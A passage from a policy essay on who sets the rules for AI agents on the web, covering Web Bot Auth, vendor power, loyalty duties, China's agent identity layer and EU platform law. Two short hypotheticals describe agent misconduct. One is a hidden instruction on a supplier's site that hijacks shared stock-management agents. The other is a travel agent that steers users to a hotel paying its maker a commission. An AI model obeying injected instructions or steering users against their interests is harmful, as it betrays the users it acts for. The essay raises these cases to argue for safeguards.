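Cloudflare is taking a similar product-first approach with Trusted Agent Delegation, the coalition that will take its latest proposals to standards bodies. Rijo reports that the coalition's November 2026 announcement also described three controls that customers could use that week. Outsiders will therefore again be commenting on a system that is already in use. Releasing a product first isn't improper, and a company whose customers have urgent needs can hardly wait two years for the IETF.

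### Why large companies write the drafts

Companies like Cloudflare have a good practical reason to write these protocols, because some problems appear only when a system handles an enormous number of requests, and few organisations have one to test. If a popular agent's key directory went offline for an hour and every site deleted its saved copy of the keys, none of them could verify the agent's identity. Meunier and Major therefore tell sites to keep a saved key unless they can reach the directory and the key is gone. They also tell sites to limit how much data they fetch, because an attacker could otherwise use a false address to make a site download a huge file.

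IETF engineers have long valued "running code" because a committee that specified everything before anyone built it could easily produce a protocol that failed the first time it had to handle heavy traffic.

But this defence applies only to engineering. Experience with billions of requests helps someone decide how long to save a key, but not whether Consumer Reports should have to identify its bot. Large companies are also likely to test the cases that matter to their customers, and a bot that makes 50 visits a day isn't one of them. Vendors aren't the only ones with relevant experience, either. The BBC was serving between 10 million and 100 million pages a day to bots, and its speaker in Madrid knew first-hand how hard it was to tell them apart.

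Small bot operators may gain from the protocol even if they had no part in writing it. Nottingham points out that a bot on rented servers loses its reputation whenever its internet address changes, and can be blamed for what the new address's previous user did. A large company can avoid this by buying its own addresses, while a small one can get much the same benefit from a signature that costs almost nothing. Gillmor's fast lane is still possible, because a good reputation is still hard to build. Which effect is larger will depend on how sites treat signed bots they have never heard of.

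Taking part in the IETF is free in principle, since anyone can read the drafts and write to the mailing list, but the main obstacle is time. Parecki's schedule for the July 2026 meeting lists seven sessions from Wednesday to Friday, totalling 12 and a half hours. Two were for OAuth, one for Web Bot Auth and one for a possible new group on agent protocols. Okta employs Parecki to work on standards, while the developer of the swimming pool agent would have to follow the same debates in her spare time. Web Bot Auth's main draft alone went through ten versions between May 2025 and September 2026.

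Public-interest groups can still have influence when they find people with the time and expertise. Gillmor has long worked as a technologist for the ACLU, and Cooper runs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy. Both were among the critics in Montréal, where Cooper argued that commercial companies would be fine and that the group should focus on independent bot operators with few resources. According to the minutes, several people worried about what would happen to a Consumer Reports bot, but nobody spoke for Consumer Reports.

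## What would make private rule-making acceptable

Anyone can object to Web Bot Auth at an IETF meeting, but Cloudflare alone decides which agents its default settings block. Microsoft likewise decides which powers its customers can't give to an agent. Few people would want a public vote on every such rule, since many of them respond to attacks that change from week to week. But people who have to live under a company's rules can reasonably ask for some things in return. The rules are legitimate, in the sense used here, to the extent that those people get:

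- Published rules, so that an agent's maker knows the conditions before building the agent.
- Reasons for a refusal, including the rule that the company applied and the facts it relied on.
- An appeal to someone other than the person or program that made the decision, soon enough to be of use.
- Equal treatment, meaning that rivals' agents face the same tests as the company's own.
- Outside scrutiny, so that people with no stake in the company can check how it uses its power.

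The harder a company's rules are to avoid, the more it is obliged to meet these conditions. A forum for stamp collectors can ban agents arbitrarily because few people would be harmed, but a network that screens traffic for a fifth of the web's domains has much greater obligations. Google met several of these conditions when it removed Entrust, since it published its reasons and relied on a public record.

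These standards cover only procedure, so a bad rule could meet them all. A network could publish a ban on every agent, including its own, explain each refusal and hear appeals. The ban would still keep out an agent that reads web pages aloud to a blind user. But anyone who wanted to change the ban would at least know its terms and how the network applied it.

### The case for leaving the rules to vendors

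Vendors can act quickly. Microsoft took only days to fix the Entra flaw that Mollema found, whereas a legislature may need years to pass a law. But only an emergency justifies acting before consulting the people affected, and a vendor can still consult them afterwards. Cloudflare announced its new default for pages with advertisements weeks before it took effect, which left time to consult agent makers.

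Vendors also know more about attacks than a regulator does, because they see them first. This is a good reason to let vendors draft security rules, but not to let a vendor judge complaints about itself.

Security is also good for business. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan notes that Google and Microsoft stake much of their reputation on security, and that private companies championed the encryption of web traffic. But Chan accepts that buyers may not notice weak security, or may prefer convenience.

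Smartphones show how slowly the incentive can work. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) reports that the first iPhone and Android interfaces left users' data largely unprotected from app developers. Apple and Google limited what apps could take only after several years, a number of scandals and action by the Federal Trade Commission. Anthropic similarly released MCP without a built-in way to check an agent's authority. Later versions added one based on OAuth, but it is still optional.

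Finally, customers can complain, and a vendor that ignores them may lose their business. This protects the employer that pays for Entra, provided it can switch to another vendor. It does much less for the maker of an agent that a network blocks, because the network's customers are the websites, which may never hear about the block.

### The case against

Many of the companies that make rules for agents also sell agents. Amazon combined its own shopping tools into an agent called Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, and blocked Meta's Muse that September. The risk of losing customers can discourage a platform from shutting out other companies' products if customers choose it partly for its openness. This may be why Microsoft is extending Entra identities to outside platforms. The risk is less of a deterrent when a rival's agent would come between the platform and its customers, as a shopping agent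 does when it skips the advertisements.

Another complaint, that outsiders have no vote on rules that affect them, is stronger as a demand for a hearing than for a vote. Outsiders don't vote on a shop's opening hours either, and website owners would object if the makers of agents could outvote them on whom to admit.

Governments can also use companies to do what the law would not let them do directly. *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) gives the example of US law enforcement, which bought people's flight data from airlines to avoid needing a warrant, until public scrutiny ended the programme. Boulos adds that the Justice Department can suppress speech by asking Apple to remove an app. An identity provider that records what agents do and can switch them off would be at least as useful to an official who wanted to avoid a court. However, a government could pressure a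 public registry even more easily, so this is mainly a reason to make companies publish the government requests they receive.

### A plumber in Ghent

Suppose a five-person firm in Ghent sells householders an agent that finds and reserves free slots on plumbers' websites. A large network service that protects most of those sites then starts to block the agent, showing an error page that doesn't include a reason. A customer may have misused the agent, or the service may have confused it with someone else's, as Perplexity said Cloudflare had done.

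The firm signs its requests and has published a contact address, but it has no contract with the network. It could ask each plumber for an exception, which would take weeks. It has enough money to last two months.

### Let companies build and governments watch

Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that governments mostly don't need to build the systems that agents rely on. People won't buy agents that they can't control or that can't access useful services, so companies have good reason to build spending limits, undo functions and ways for websites to tell honest agents from malicious ones.

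Platforms have less reason to deal with dangers that no single customer will pay to avoid. If several businesses use the same company's agent to manage their stock, one hidden instruction on a supplier's website could hijack the agent at every one of them. Chan compares this to finance, where US regulators standardised emergency halts in share trading only after the crash of 1987.

Chan proposes that governments monitor whether private systems are secure, interoperable and neutral, meaning that they work well for all agents, whoever made them. For example, consumer protection agencies could test new agents and the systems around them. If the tests found serious problems, governments could bring companies together, regulate or set up public institutions. Governments are clearly needed from the start only to provide access to official records, so that an agent can prove that an identity document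 is genuine.

When Chan wrote, there was "no evidence yet" of problems with neutrality or interoperability. There is now evidence of problems with neutrality. The essay gave the hypothetical example of an interface with higher limits for preferred agents. Slack's limits on commercial apps from outside its marketplace are a real example, and Meta's terms for WhatsApp went further by shutting out rival assistants.

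The evidence on interoperability is more mixed. Many vendors support MCP, but South and DataRobot both warn that agents' identities carry over poorly from one platform to another. This doesn't show that vendors made their products incompatible on purpose, but even unintended incompatibility can keep customers from moving their agents.

Neutrality therefore now requires more than monitoring under the essay's own test. Someone who still prefers light regulation could reply that the European Commission dealt with WhatsApp under existing competition law, though that law is slow and doesn't reach every company.

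Monitoring would help the firm in Ghent slowly, if at all. An agency might test 200 agents and find that the network blocked those from small makers far more often than those from large ones. That finding would be a strong argument for new rules, but it would not explain why the network blocked the firm's agent, and the firm might have closed by then.

### Credentials that travel with the agent

In *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Chaffer is more worried about who controls identity. If agents depend on a few companies' registries, those companies decide which agents count as legitimate. Chaffer would prefer open protocols that let an agent carry its credentials between platforms and let any service check them. On this view, Amazon is right that agents must identify themselves, but it need not control how they do so. An agent would act for the user who delegated authority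 to it, but only where the platform permits.

Chaffer proposes minimum "Know Your Agent" standards, which borrow from the checks banks make on their customers. As with South and colleagues' proposed delegation tokens, a service could check the agent, its principal and the limits of its authority. The standards would also require records showing whether the agent stayed within those limits.

Open protocols don't remove the problem of who makes the rules, because somebody has to write the protocols. Most of the people drafting Web Bot Auth work for large technology companies. Chaffer wants affected groups to help design and oversee the standards, but does not explain who would decide when publishers and agent makers disagree, as they did in Montréal.

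A credential also cannot force anyone to admit the agent that holds it. Chaffer recognises this and calls the power of those who control the interfaces "bottleneck power". An agent with impeccable credentials might still be unable to compare prices across shops. Two people who gave their agents identical instructions could then get very different results, a problem Chaffer calls agentic inequality.

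The firm would benefit most from portable credentials if the network had made a mistake. The firm could use them to prove which requests were its own and to show a clean record from other networks. But if the network had decided it didn't want booking agents on its customers' sites, the credentials would only make the firm's agent easier to recognise and block.

### Rights for users and duties for builders

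Boulos wants people to have a legal right to access their own data and the systems they depend on, using whatever software they choose. A platform could not then turn away a customer for using an agent. Boulos thinks competition law is too narrow for this purpose because it corrects abuses by monopolies, whereas refusing outside tools is normal practice across the industry. Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, a company that makes tools for AI agents and would probably gain from such a right.

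The strongest objection is about security, because a shop that must admit every customer's agent must admit badly made ones too. A workable right would need exceptions for agents that cause harm, and someone other than the shop would have to decide when an exception applied. The ACCESS Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, avoids some of the difficulty by being much narrower. It would require large platforms to provide interfaces through which an outside agent could examine, and perhaps remove, the personal data they hold about its user, but it would not give agents a right to shop.

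Genasci Smith and colleagues are concerned with a different danger, that the agent itself may not serve its user. A travel agent program might book an expensive hotel because the hotel's owner pays its maker a commission, and the user would never see the cheaper rooms it passed over. They propose a duty of loyalty like the one a lawyer owes a client. The duty would apply to the companies that develop and deploy an agent, since nobody can usefully sue software that has no money. Those companies would have to:

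- disclose commissions and other business ties that could influence the agent;
- not steer users to their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests;
- get informed consent before using data from the agent's work for anything except the user's instructions;
- get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones.

The duty would start in fields like health and finance, where professionals already owe a similar one. It could eventually cover platforms' own agents too. Amazon does not tell users of Alexa for Shopping how the agent weighs Amazon's products against competitors' products, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues.

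They concede that lawsuits alone couldn't enforce the duty, because users rarely notice a breach and each loses little. They also propose that companies report serious incidents to the FTC. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, proposed in June 2026, would have the FTC keep a registry of trusted agent providers that meet basic privacy and security standards. It would also direct NIST to develop methods for verifying agents, but Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that it wouldn't require registered companies to use those methods.

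An access right might help the firm's customers if it covered public booking pages as well as private accounts. Even then, the network could block an agent for abuse, and the firm couldn't dispute an accusation it hadn't seen. A duty of loyalty would apply to the firm rather than the network, so the firm would have to tell householders, for example, if plumbers paid it for bookings. The network might trust the firm if it qualified for a European version of Warner's registry, but a company with five staff would have to bear the cost of qualifying.

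### China's identity layer for agents

Governments could run some of the infrastructure themselves. China has built a national identity layer for agents, which He, Shan and colleagues describe in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026). They work for the company and state bodies involved. They wrote the paper before the public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026, so it is evidence of the system's design but not of how well it works.

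The system is meant to let a legal authority trace an agent to its owner while the owner remains anonymous to every business the agent deals with. An individual would use it as follows:

1. She proves her identity once to a service of the Ministry of Public Security, which includes a facial check.
2. The ministry confirms to a second agency, the State Information Center, that she is a real person. It sends a reference number instead of her name.
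3. She links her agent to that record. The State Information Center issues a credential showing that a verified person stands behind the agent, without saying who.
4. The agent presents proof of this credential to each service that asks for it, and the service keeps a record.
5. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority can order the State Information Center to hand over the reference number, and then order the ministry to match it to a name.

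The ministry knows only the person and the State Information Center knows only the agent, so neither can identify an agent's owner alone. A data breach at a shop would expose the agent's identifier but not the owner's name. This is an advantage over schemes in which people identify themselves to each platform.

The protection is much weaker against the state. Both agencies are part of it, and He and colleagues acknowledge that no technical barrier stops an authority that can compel both. The system doesn't notify people when someone traces them. Each agency may log its own part of a trace, but no outside body can currently combine the logs, so a pattern of abuse would be hard to detect. The State Information Center can also link all of a person's agents into a single profile without knowing their name.

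A criminal could also evade the system by paying a stranger to pass the identity check and then linking any number of agents in the stranger's name, so that a trace would lead to the stranger.

Government agencies can also ask the State Information Center to blocklist an owner. Services that check credentials would then reject the owner's agents at their next request. He et al. say that questions remain open, including which agencies may ask, whether an owner can appeal and whether anyone will publish figures. Registration is voluntary for now, but doing without a credential will become harder if more services require one.

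Public ownership therefore doesn't guarantee that people will be given reasons for a decision or a way to appeal it. He and colleagues argue that such a design is defensible only where courts credibly constrain those who can trace people, and they decline to judge whether China meets that condition.

With a similar system in Europe, the firm could prove that a registered company stood behind its agent, but the network could still refuse the agent. If a government agency had ordered the block, the firm could be worse off than before, because every service that checked credentials would reject its agent.

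### Rules that several organisations share

Companies can also govern agents jointly, without leaving the rules to one vendor or a state. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, calls this federated governance. Several organisations put their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, and none of them controls the whole environment. The open internet, by contrast, has no central authority, and any governance there is polycentric, meaning it comes from many separate bodies.

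A federation could suit the plumbing trade. A plumbers' association, the network and several makers of booking agents could agree on how often an agent may visit a site, what it must disclose and who hears complaints. As a member, the firm would have a right to an explanation. But Reid and colleagues warn that members' conflicting incentives create new ways for such systems to fail. Large members might, for instance, set entry conditions that a five-person newcomer couldn't meet. The agreement also wouldn't cover plumbers who hadn't joined.

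### What European law already gives the firm

The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 already requires some platforms to do several things on the list. They must write their terms in plain language and usually give at least 15 days' notice of changes. A platform that suspends a business's product must state its reasons by the time the suspension takes effect. It must normally give 30 days' notice before ending its service to the business altogether. All but small platforms must run a free complaints process and name outside mediators. A platform must also disclose any advantages it gives its own products, though this Regulation doesn't forbid them.

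These rights would help the firm if an app store removed its agent, because the store connects the firm with consumers. They don't help against the network, because the Regulation covers services that bring businesses and consumers together, and Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, reads it as requiring contracts with both. The network only filters traffic and has no contract with either the firm or the householders. The Digital Services Act, a later EU law, makes hosting companies explain why they removed a user's content or suspended an account, but the firm doesn't store anything with the network.

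Even the existing rights may not last. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the Regulation as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to Göhsl, the Commission believes that newer laws have made much of the Regulation redundant. By June 2026 the member states largely agreed on the repeal, according to the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that they settled their position on the whole package in October and now have to negotiate with the European Parliament. The parties in Parliament were still far apart that month, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

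The Regulation therefore still appears to be in force in early December 2026. If the repeal goes through, parts of the Regulation may survive for a while. The Digital Markets Act borrows some of its definitions, and BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, an automated summary, indicates that provisions cited in other laws would remain until lawmakers amend those laws, or until the end of 2032 at the latest.

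The firm most urgently needs the network to tell it what went wrong. Lawmakers could extend the right to receive reasons and file a complaint to cover makers of agents, even those with no contract. Networks would object that they block too many bots to explain every block, and that detailed explanations would help attackers. Both problems would be smaller if the right covered only operators that sign their requests and name a responsible company. The network could automatically send these operators a short reason and have a person review any complaint, while keeping the block in place.

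Some attackers would sign their requests too, so the explanations couldn't reveal exactly how the network detects abuse. But even a brief message such as "one of your users is testing stolen cards" would let the firm find that user. It would also give honest operators a better reason to identify themselves.
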